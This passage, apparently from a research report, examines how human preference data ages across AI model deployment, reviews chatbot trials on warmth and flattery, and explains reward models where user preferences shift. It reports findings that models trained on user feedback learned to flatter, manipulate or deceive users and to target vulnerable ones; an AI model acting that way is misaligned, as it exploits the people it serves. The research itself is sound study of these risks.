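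People can also give a system newer preferences while they use it. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests that people who miss an old model use memory, past chats and custom instructions to adjust the tone and length of a new model's replies. An instruction from this morning to keep replies short is only a few hours old, but the model still needs older training data to interpret it, for example to decide how short a reply should be.

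OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models, or train them further on the customer's own examples. On 6 January 2027, it will stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs, but their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. A company that taught a model its preferred style in 2026 may therefore keep using that model without being able to retrain it through the same service.

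### How long developers keep models in service

The main AI companies publish retirement dates for the models that developers build products on through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The table uses Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns and Google's list of model versions. The starting dates are release dates for Google's models and the dates in the models' names for Anthropic's and OpenAI's, such as 20250514 for Claude Opus 4.

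| Model | Starting date | End of access for developers | Deployment window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
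| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (to come) | 15 months |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 (to come) | 30 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (to come) | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (to come) | 21 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (to come) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (to come) | 16 months |
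| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (to come) | 17 months |
| GPT Image 2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 (to come) | 10 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |

Most of these windows last between one and two years. Some may be a few weeks shorter than they look, because the date in a model's name can be slightly earlier than its public release. The table leaves out models with no fixed end date, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a version date of 1 October 2025 and was still active in early December 2026.

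Anthropic has been retiring its models sooner after release. The three Claude 3 models from early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months, while the 2025 models that have already retired lasted 12 to 14. This fits the company's statement that it has usually deprecated models around a year after release. A deprecated model still works but has a planned retirement, so people can use it for some months longer.

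Notice periods set a minimum for that extra time. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It gave exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about six months for Claude Opus 3. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for image models and specialised versions, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. GPT-5 is getting the full six months. OpenAI's page lists only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with no reason given there.

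None of these companies gives outdated preferences as a reason for retiring models. Anthropic says it retires them because it needs capacity for new ones. Retirement still limits target age, because customers have to move to another model, but a developer with spare capacity might keep an old model running indefinitely.

Some models stop being available much sooner. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months later. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A product that still requests the older model now gets replies from the newer one, so the age of the preference data behind its replies can change even if its developer does nothing.

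These quick replacements may share much of their preference data. Google's summary describes models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) as based on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Google may have collected new judgements for each model, but a later release date doesn't prove that it did.

### ChatGPT users move on sooner than developers

A model can remain available through an API for months after it is removed from a chatbot. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but its API shutdown is due 11 months later, on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 was also due to leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after its release, while developers can use it for 16 months.

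So two people can use the same model at very different target ages. Someone chatting with GPT-5 in January 2026 was using a five-month-old model. Someone who asks a shop's help assistant a question in early December 2026 may still reach GPT-5, by then nearly 16 months old, without knowing which model it is.

The deployment windows in the table may be too short for some customers, because the API shutdown dates don't apply to everyone. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms it operates, and partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own.

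### Downloadable models have no enforced end

A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, a family of downloadable models whose training summary lists human-preference data. Someone who saves a copy could still run it in 2036, when the human judgements used in its training would be at least ten years old.

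Better models usually appear within months, and most people probably switch to them. People are more likely to keep an old model where replacing it is inconvenient, for example in a machine without an internet connection or a hospital system that needs new approval after every change. People who download a model can also train it further on new judgements, which customers of a closed model can do only if its owner allows it.

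Retired models may also come back. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and hopes to make old models publicly available again. If it brought back Claude Opus 3 in 2030, people would be using a model trained on preferences from 2024 or earlier. Those who chose it for its character might want a model trained on older preferences, and that would be a current preference of theirs.

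### The average age in use

The age at retirement is a worst case, because most uses happen earlier. To find the average, take the age of the judgements at release and add the average time between release and use:

$$\text{average target age} = A + \frac{\int_0^D t\,u(t)\,dt}{\int_0^D u(t)\,dt}$$

A is the average age at release, D is the length of the deployment window, and u(t) is the amount of use t months after release. If people use the model at a constant rate, the fraction equals D/2. In the example at the start of this section, the judgements were six months old on average at release and the model was in service for 15 months. The average target age in use is therefore 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 months, compared with 21 months at retirement.

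Use is rarely so even. If it falls steadily to zero, the average time from release to use is D/3, and the average target age in the example is 11 months. If use grows steadily from zero until the shutdown, as it might for a developer whose product is gaining customers, the average time is 2D/3 and the average target age is 16 months.

ChatGPT models seem to get most of their use soon after release. By late January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and most had moved to GPT-5.2, released the month before. Most people probably use whichever model a chatbot offers first, so the move doesn't show that they liked GPT-5.2 better. But target age depends on which model they use, whatever their reason.

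A small share of late use also has little effect on the average. Suppose that 90% of a model's use is spread evenly over six months in a chatbot and 10% is spread evenly over 16 months through the API. The average time from release to use is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 months, only half a month longer than for chatbot use alone. The average for API use alone is still eight months.

The next table combines three deployment windows with two assumed ages for the preference data at release. An age of three months would mean the developer had collected new judgements for the model, while 12 months would mean it had reused a good deal of older data. All the figures assume that use is spread evenly over the deployment window.

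| Deployment window | Average, if 3 months old at release | Average, if 12 months old at release | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (GPT-5 in ChatGPT) | 6 months | 15 months | 9 or 18 months |
| 16 months (GPT-5 for developers) | 11 months | 20 months | 19 or 28 months |
| 29 months (GPT-4o for developers) | 17.5 months | 26.5 months | 32 or 41 months |

Someone who always switches to the newest model doesn't necessarily get one trained on newer preferences. Suppose a developer collects comparisons in January 2024 and uses them to train models released in August 2025 and August 2026. The judgements are 19 months old when the first model comes out and 31 months old when the second does, and they keep getting older until the developer collects new ones.

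## When using an AI system changes what people prefer

Target age is the same for everyone who uses a given model on a given day, but preference change caused by using the model starts with each person's first conversation. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in October. Maria uses it daily from then on, and Tom first tries it in January. At that point, the judgements behind its replies are equally old for both of them, but Maria has used it for three months and Tom is just starting. If using the chatbot changes what people like, its replies may suit Tom but no longer suit Maria.

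The surveys of attitudes and values can't show how large such changes are. The American interviews ended in 2014 and the Dutch panel in 2020, before chatbots like these were in common use, so both measured how people change without such chatbots. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline the natural reward evolution, the course a person's preferences would take if the AI system did nothing, and define influence as any departure from it. That departure can be large even when preferences would change very slowly on their own.

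Randomised trials can measure how using an AI system changes people's preferences. If researchers assign people to different chatbots at random, participants' unreliable answers and the ordinary drift in their preferences should affect every group about equally. If the groups' preferences clearly differ after a month, the chatbots probably caused the difference.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

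For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They all used Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers adjusted its behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction.

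The chatbot had five settings, ranging from cold to warm. At the warmest, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and tried to build a friendship. At the coldest, it was formal and distant. The middle setting left the model unchanged. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting, a subject (emotional topics or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 90% of participants reached the final session.

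Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within either study.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold versions for engagingness after the first conversation, and 4 points higher after the twentieth.

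Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to habituation, in which people respond less to something as they meet it repeatedly. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, but ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions. Together, the two trends narrowed the gap by 0.36 points per conversation, or 6.8 points over the 19 conversations after the first.

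The warm and cold versions of the chatbot scored almost the same on helpfulness, with a difference of 0.2 points that stayed stable throughout the month. But helpfulness ratings from people who discussed their emotions fell by about 5 points over the month relative to ratings from people who discussed politics.

The fading could be temporary, like tiring of a song and enjoying it again after a break. Nobody rated the chatbot again after several weeks without it, so the trial can't show whether its appeal would have returned. Comparing Monday's ratings with the previous Friday's would be one way to look for a quick recovery.

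People also came to want the warm versions more while enjoying them less. At the end of the month, those who had used a warm version were 5.8 points out of 100 more likely than those with a cold one to say they would seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. They also felt an average of 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month in all groups, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Their sense that it understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

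For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while liking decreased. Random error alone would produce some such cases, so the comparison between versions is more informative. The warm versions led to about one extra case for every 23 users.

### What first impressions leave out

Developers usually train on judgements of single replies or short conversations. In this trial, the warm versions' lead in engagingness was almost three times as large in the first conversation as in the twentieth. A developer using only first-conversation judgements would still have been right that the warm versions were more engaging, because they led throughout, but would have overestimated their later lead. That overestimate matters when the developer has to weigh engagingness against drawbacks of warmth.

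Suppose a developer adds up the ratings for engagingness and helpfulness, and that warmth makes a chatbot 6 points less helpful (in the trial, warmth made no difference to helpfulness). In the first conversation, the warm version is rated 11 points more engaging, so its total is 11 − 6 = 5 points higher. By the twentieth, its total is 2 points lower. A reward model trained on first conversations would still favour the warm version after people had stopped preferring it.

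In Kirk and colleagues' tests of the model itself, warmth increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The rate rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tested to 89% at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than any they used in the trial.

People also tend to like flattering chatbots at first. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three chatbots for three turns each. One agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 55% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but weren't more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

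People judge some qualities of a chatbot more favourably as they use it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found that people considered the chatbot slightly more useful with each session and became slightly more willing to take its advice, whether or not it was personalised. People's first impressions may therefore overstate a chatbot's charm and understate how useful they will find it.

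Collecting newer data doesn't solve this problem if the new data also comes from first conversations. A judgement from this morning has a target age of almost zero, but a judge using the model for the first time can't report how she will feel about it in a month. To find that out, a developer has to ask people who have used it for a month.

People may also bring habits from one AI system to their first conversation with a new one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 people who already used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. The participants talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their opinions of it moved towards their opinions of their own companions. The study had no comparison group of people without companions.

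### From people to AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether using ChatGPT for a month changes whom people want to talk to. Working with OpenAI, they asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants chose whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both AI and a person.

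| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a person, before | Chose a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The overall shifts are small, at 0.12 standard deviations in each direction, but the differences between topics are more striking. If people who had personal conversations would otherwise have changed as the non-personal group did, those conversations raised the share choosing AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing a person by 8.8.

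Those numbers call for caution because the two groups already differed before the study. In the personal group, 31.6% chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, that gap is more than three standard errors, which random assignment would rarely produce. The gap may exist because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot dropped out of the personal group. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choices, which helps, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

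They also ran two shorter experiments, in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Most of the gap seems to come from the people who talked to a stranger, rather than from those who spent five minutes with an AI. When Shi and colleagues asked people beforehand to choose a partner, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the stranger group preferred AI. That share rose by about 2 points after a conversation with an AI and fell by about 17 after one with a stranger. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Talking to a stranger may have made people more willing to talk to strangers, but the experiments had no comparison group that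 talked to nobody.

Some of the change came from people learning about the AI. After talking to it, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Some may therefore have chosen it because they now thought it was a better listener, not because they wanted something different.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with similar versions of the chatbot. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version, or to no AI. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the effects of flattery may be larger than in ordinary use.

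People are usually more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask an AI. This gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering version of the AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

That doesn't prove that anyone's preferences changed. Each person was asked about the chatbot they had used, so people may have liked the flattering one better as a source of advice. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions is better evidence of a change, because that question was about the same thing in every group. The flattery group scored 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

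The appeal of flattery didn't clearly wear off, whereas the warm chatbots in the British trial became less engaging over time. People felt increasingly understood by the flattering version, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions, while the British participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it's hard to tell why their results differed, but a developer can't assume that users will tire of a chatbot's manner.

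These trials measured outcomes only during the weeks of use or at the end, so they don't show how long the effects last once people stop. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation group, in which warmth had no clear effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. So one conversation probably has little lasting effect, but the effects of a month of daily use could fade within days or last for years.

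### Putting the user's preferences inside the model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in a situation s takes an action a, which leads to a new situation, and a fixed formula gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person to this description. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's action can change θ as well as the situation:

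$$(s_t, \theta_t) \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}), \qquad \text{reward at time } t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The stationarity assumption means that θ never changes. Ordinary drift is change in θ that would happen whatever the system did, while influence is change in θ that depends on a.

The reward in this formula depends on the person's preferences at the moment of each action, as it does for a system that learns from clicks. For example, suppose a user has two conversations with a chatbot. At first, she gives plain replies a score of 5 and flattering replies a 3. If the first reply flatters her, she gets used to it, and by the second conversation she gives flattering replies a 9 and plain replies a 2.

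| First reply | Second reply | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Plain | Flattering | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Flattering | Plain | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The replies that training favours depend on the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which rewards are added up. With a horizon of one, each reply is scored separately, so the first reply is plain, because a plain reply scores 5 and a flattering one scores 3. She never gets used to flattery, and the second reply is plain too. With a horizon of two, flattering her twice scores 12, while two plain replies score 10. Flattery lowers the score in the first conversation but raises it by more in the second. Nobody has to intend this, since training selects only for the highest total.

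Whether the flattery did her good depends on whether we judge it by her original or her later preferences. By her original scores, two flattering replies are worth 6 in total and two plain replies are worth 10. By her later scores, the flattering replies are worth 18 and the plain ones 4. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no behavior is best under all the preferences the person might come to have.

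In their example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob rates the first theory −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each later one 100. He rates being left alone 10 at each step. Over two steps, the ratings total 0 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and 20 if it leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so training with a horizon of three or more steps rewards the system for converting him.

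They then use the same numbers for an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge but is glad of the later ones. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and object to influencing Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical.

### Why a shorter horizon isn't enough

A short horizon would protect Bob, and it rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can reward other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the site less later. A system that counts only the next click learns to use clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that the click isn't worth the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

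A short horizon also fails if the system has already influenced the person before they give a rating. If Bob gives his rating after a conspiracy theory has convinced him, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, so training rewards the influence even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception in chatbots can arise this way, because judges read a reply before they score it, and a reply that wins them over scores higher whether or not it deserves to.

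Always following a person's original preferences doesn't work reliably either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original preference would encourage him to become a poet, and to remain one even after he had come to hate it.

Retraining the reward model does not necessarily help either. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will say that he wants more of them, and a new reward model will learn that preference. The new data would predict his choices correctly, but it would describe preferences that the earlier system had created.

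Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each rule either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the best action under it was sometimes to do nothing.

### Habituation, persuasion and trained influence

Habituation changes how strongly someone responds to a familiar thing. Persuasion, in a broad sense, changes what someone believes or wants, through argument or experience. Exposure to a model can cause both, even if the model never changes. An effect counts as trained influence only if training favoured the behaviour that caused it because that behaviour changed people in ways that raised the system's score.

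The three trials show exposure effects. Habituation is clearest in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the appeal of warmth faded. The greater interest in AI companionship and the shift from people to AI count as persuasion in the broad sense, although some of that shift came from people learning what AI could do. Ibrahim and colleagues' result for social satisfaction may belong here too, if flattery changed what people expected from one another.

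None of the trials shows trained influence. The researchers chose the differences in behaviour themselves, with a steering vector, written instructions or assigned topics, and nobody rewarded a model for changing the participants. The original models may have become warm or flattering because judges liked such replies, but that isn't enough to show trained influence. Training can favour warmth for its immediate appeal and change users' preferences only as a side effect. (Carroll and colleagues use a wider definition of an incentive to influence, which includes side effects.)

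Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on first impressions could explain this, but so could companies deciding to make their products friendlier.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. The users weren't real people, though, and manipulating someone into giving a good rating doesn't require a lasting change in what they want.

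To test for trained influence in people, researchers could train two copies of a model, one to earn high ratings in a first conversation and the other to earn the highest total over a month. They could then compare how far each copy moved its users' preferences, using a group that had neither copy as a baseline. They would also need to check how the changes varied among users, not just the average. If a system moved 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by only one point. The margin of error for interest in AI companionship in the British trial was about 2.6 points, so even a trial of that size could miss a one-point change.

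## Which time window decides whether the assumption holds

The stationarity assumption is reasonable for most attitudes and values, because they change little during collection, training and deployment. Tastes may change enough to matter if deployment lasts long enough. For preferences about how an AI system behaves, a few weeks of use may matter more than the age of the training data. It also matters whether the developer wants to predict one person's answers or the average of thousands, because random error hides drift in individual answers but largely cancels out in the average.

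### Old and new judgements in one dataset

If preferences move slowly and steadily while a developer collects judgements, the dataset's average reflects roughly what people wanted halfway through. A one-year collection window then makes the data about six months older and does little other harm. But if preferences flip partway through, the old and new judgements contradict each other, and training averages them into a preference that nobody held.

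Son and colleagues designed their method of down-weighting older comparisons for datasets like this. They call it non-stationary direct preference optimization, or NS-DPO. Like ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), it compares the model in training with a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. For a prompt x, a preferred reply a and a rejected reply a′, it calculates:

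$$h = \tau \left[\log \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi(a'|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|x)}\right]$$

Here, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and τ controls how closely training keeps the two together. The number h takes the place of the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting it through the logistic function σ gives the probability that the person would choose a. Training then minimises this loss over all the comparisons:

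$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here tᵢ is the time step of comparison i, and T is the present. If γ is 1, all comparisons count equally, and the method is ordinary DPO. If γ is 0.95, the value Son and colleagues used in many of their tests, the newest comparison has a weight of 1, and a comparison from 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.08.

Down-weighting old comparisons also discards useful information if preferences haven't changed. With 100 equally large time steps and γ at 0.95, the weighted data estimates an average about as precisely as 39 unweighted steps would. The standard error is about 60% larger than with equal weights on all 100 steps. Down-weighting is worthwhile only if ignoring drift would cause more error than that.

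Son and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a model trained this way can lose, compared with the best model for the preferences at time T. The proof covers a simplified class of models that score replies by a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of reward is, with high probability, at most:

$$d \times \sqrt{B_T} \times n^{-1/4}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, and B_T is an upper limit on how far the best weights move in total during collection. If B_T stays the same, halving the limit on the method's error takes 16 times as many comparisons. With fixed preferences, the error limit for standard methods shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

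The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. It requires the developer to already know B_T, which also determines the γ used in the proof, but a developer who knew how much preferences had moved would have solved much of the problem. It also covers only preferences at time T, not those in the months after release.

All the drift in the experiments was simulated. In the simplest test, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps and gradually changed the underlying preferences between steps 34 and 66. They also trained Meta's language model Llama 2 on three kinds of altered dataset. The first switched automatic judges partway through, the second moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the third blended survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil.

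On the blended surveys, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of choices correctly, while methods that ignored dates got about 55% right. The gap was as large as 20% when a sudden change came late and affected nearly all comparisons. Without drift, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped.

These are good results, but for the switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. This made the test easier than real use, but it may not matter much, since a wide range of γ values worked in the simplest test.

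The tests differ from real use even more in how strongly preferences drift. In the test with two automatic judges, the preferred answer changed in 50% to 100% of comparisons after the switch, and ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when that share was 70% or less. Real values move far less. The Dutch panel suggests that people's true positions correlate at 0.983 from one year to the next. If those positions follow a bell curve, only about 6% of people would cross the midpoint in a year.

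Down-weighting older answers would therefore rarely do much about ordinary drift when the collection window is a year or less. It makes more sense for a developer that combines several years of data or whose collection window includes a major public event. Keswani and colleagues add that down-weighting suits real changes of preference, and that methods designed for unreliable labels suit random changes. If a judge's answers vary only because she is tired or undecided, giving the latest ones more weight makes the result noisier.

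### Predicting one person from an old answer

After the collection window closes, a developer needs to know how much less useful a judgement becomes as it ages. For example, the developer may have one answer from a person and want to predict that person's true preference some years later.

On the day of the answer, its correlation with the person's true preference is √rel, where rel is again the reliability. Let ρ(a) be the correlation between people's true preferences a years apart. If random errors have nothing to do with later changes, the old answer's correlation with the later preference is √rel × ρ(a). Squaring this gives the share of the differences between people that the old answer can predict, so the share it can't predict is:

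$$\text{error}(a) = 1 - rel \times \rho(a)^2$$

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 means the answer doesn't improve the prediction. For the Dutch values, reliability is 0.541 and yearly retention is 0.983, so ρ(a) = 0.983^a.

| Age of the answer | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.541 | 0.459 |
| Three months | 1 − 0.541 × 0.983^0.5 | 0.464 |
| Two years | 1 − 0.541 × 0.983^4 | 0.495 |

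Two years of drift add 0.036 to the error, while unreliability adds 0.459, almost 13 times as much. At this rate, drift would take about 55 years to add as much error as unreliability does. A developer who wants to know one person's values would gain far more by asking twice than by asking more recently.

Other studies give similar retention figures. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* measured adults' attitudes ten years apart and corrected for measurement error. The correlations were 0.84 for religious attitudes and 0.82 for views on social issues, which imply a yearly retention of about 0.98. *personality over time a historic review* (2021) gives an example in which religious values have a retest correlation of 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after 20, which implies a yearly retention of 0.988.

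Some attitudes may change faster. *The influence of social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism on environmentalism* followed people for five years. Retention from one round to the next was 0.97 to 0.98 for authoritarianism, but 0.78 to 0.83 for support for hierarchy between social groups. The lower figures may include random error, which makes change look faster than it is. But even if yearly retention were 0.80, the error after two years would be 0.78 with the Dutch reliability, and more than half of that error would still come from noise.

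Reliability varies too. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* examined 293 questions and found that 62 had a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions. At a reliability of 0.85, the error starts at 0.15 and reaches 0.21 after two years, so noise still contributes more than change over time. If comparisons of chatbot replies are only as reliable as the behavioural risk tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed (0.25), the error starts at 0.75 and reaches 0.77 after two years.

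Panel surveys show the same imbalance without relying on this formula. Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting personal change typically accounts for 3 to 8% of the variance in people's answers, while error and temporary fluctuations account for 22 to 37%. Some of their panels ran for decades, much longer than any AI model stays in service.

With many answers from the same person, though, drift can become a larger source of error than noise. Averaging independent answers reduces noise but not drift. With the Dutch figures, the effect of two years' drift exceeds the remaining noise once 13 answers are averaged. If a personal model learns from hundreds of a user's choices, and the errors in those choices are mostly independent, most of the model's error two years later will come from drift.

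### What training and deployment add

Training time matters mainly because the judgements get older. If a developer collects them all before a nine-month run, roughly the longest that makes sense, the error for the Dutch values rises from 0.459 to 0.473 over the run. Most developers need their judgements late in training, so the usual increase is probably smaller. Judgements collected during training are fresher, but collection then extends over the training window, and a sudden change in preferences partway through could put conflicting judgements into the data.

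Preference data usually ages more during deployment than during training. If GPT-4o's preference data included reused judgements, some could be 41 months old when OpenAI shuts the model down for developers. At that age, the error for the Dutch values would be 0.52, compared with 0.46 for a new answer, so a long deployment window still makes little difference.

Tastes may be different. The earlier estimate from faces and shapes, which assumed a reliability of 0.74, implies a yearly retention between 0.605 and 0.875. The error starts at 0.26 and reaches between 0.57 and 0.90 after two years. Drift accounts for more of the error than noise after five to 19 months, and many models last much longer than that.

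That estimate is very rough, though, and Chang and colleagues' film ratings suggest a milder problem, because ignoring the dates of ratings made predictions only somewhat worse, even over many years. So the assumption that tastes are fixed is most likely to be a poor approximation during deployment, but nobody has shown that it usually is.

### Predicting a group's average

For a pooled reward model, noise and drift swap places. When n randomly chosen people give one answer each, the standard error of their average is 1/√n, measured in standard deviations of the answers. It shrinks as more people answer, but drift doesn't. If the average moves by 0.02 standard deviations a year, the total squared error after a years is:

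$$\frac{1}{n} + (0.02 \times a)^2$$

Over 18 months, the average moves by 0.03 standard deviations. With a sample of n people, the standard error is 1/√n standard deviations, so drift outweighs sampling error once n is greater than about 1,100. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.01, a third of the drift.

On these assumptions, 100,000 answers collected 18 months ago estimate today's average only about as accurately as 1,100 new answers. Adding another million old answers would hardly improve the estimate.

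The number of judges also matters, because extra answers from the same person can't show how other people differ. If each judge gives unlimited answers, and their reliability is again 0.541, drift outweighs sampling error only when there are more than about 600 judges. A developer with 100,000 comparisons from 300 people should worry more about who those people are than about 18 months of drift.

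Even when drift is the larger error, it can be very small. If a group is evenly split between two options, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations changes the split from 50–50 to about 51–49. American support for a law against interracial marriage fell by perhaps two percentage points every 18 months, which added up to an enormous social change over three decades. A reward model that is wrong by one or two points is still good for most purposes.

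The figure of 0.02 a year comes from universalism, which changed faster than many other values. The average change in Lersch's panels was 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. At that rate, drift would exceed sampling error only in samples of more than about 9,000 people. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, also concludes that most change in public opinion is slow and steady, and that even rapid changes usually have a plausible explanation.

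Turnover among a product's users could still move the average much faster than this.

### Exposure can outrun the calendar

A month of deployment makes the judgements in the training data a month older, which hardly matters for values and probably doesn't matter much for tastes. But a month of daily use can change what a person likes, as in the British trial, where the appeal of warmth faded. One month after a model's release, a heavy user's preferences may therefore have moved further from those in the training data than a casual user's will have by the time the model is retired.

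The trials didn't measure ρ for people who use a chatbot, so we can't use the formula to calculate how exposure affects one person's error. But if everyone's preference shifts by m standard deviations and the system doesn't adjust, the squared error rises by about m². In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, three weeks of flattery lowered people's social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations. A shift of that size in a preference would add about 0.04 to the squared error, slightly more than two years of natural drift adds for the Dutch values.

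The contrast is greater for a group's average, which moves only 0.03 in 18 months, so a shift of 0.20 is nearly seven times as large. This comparison is rough, because satisfaction isn't quite a preference and the chatbot in that trial was unusually flattering. Still, ordinary drift would matter more than exposure only if the exposure were much weaker than in the trial.

### The four kinds of preference compared

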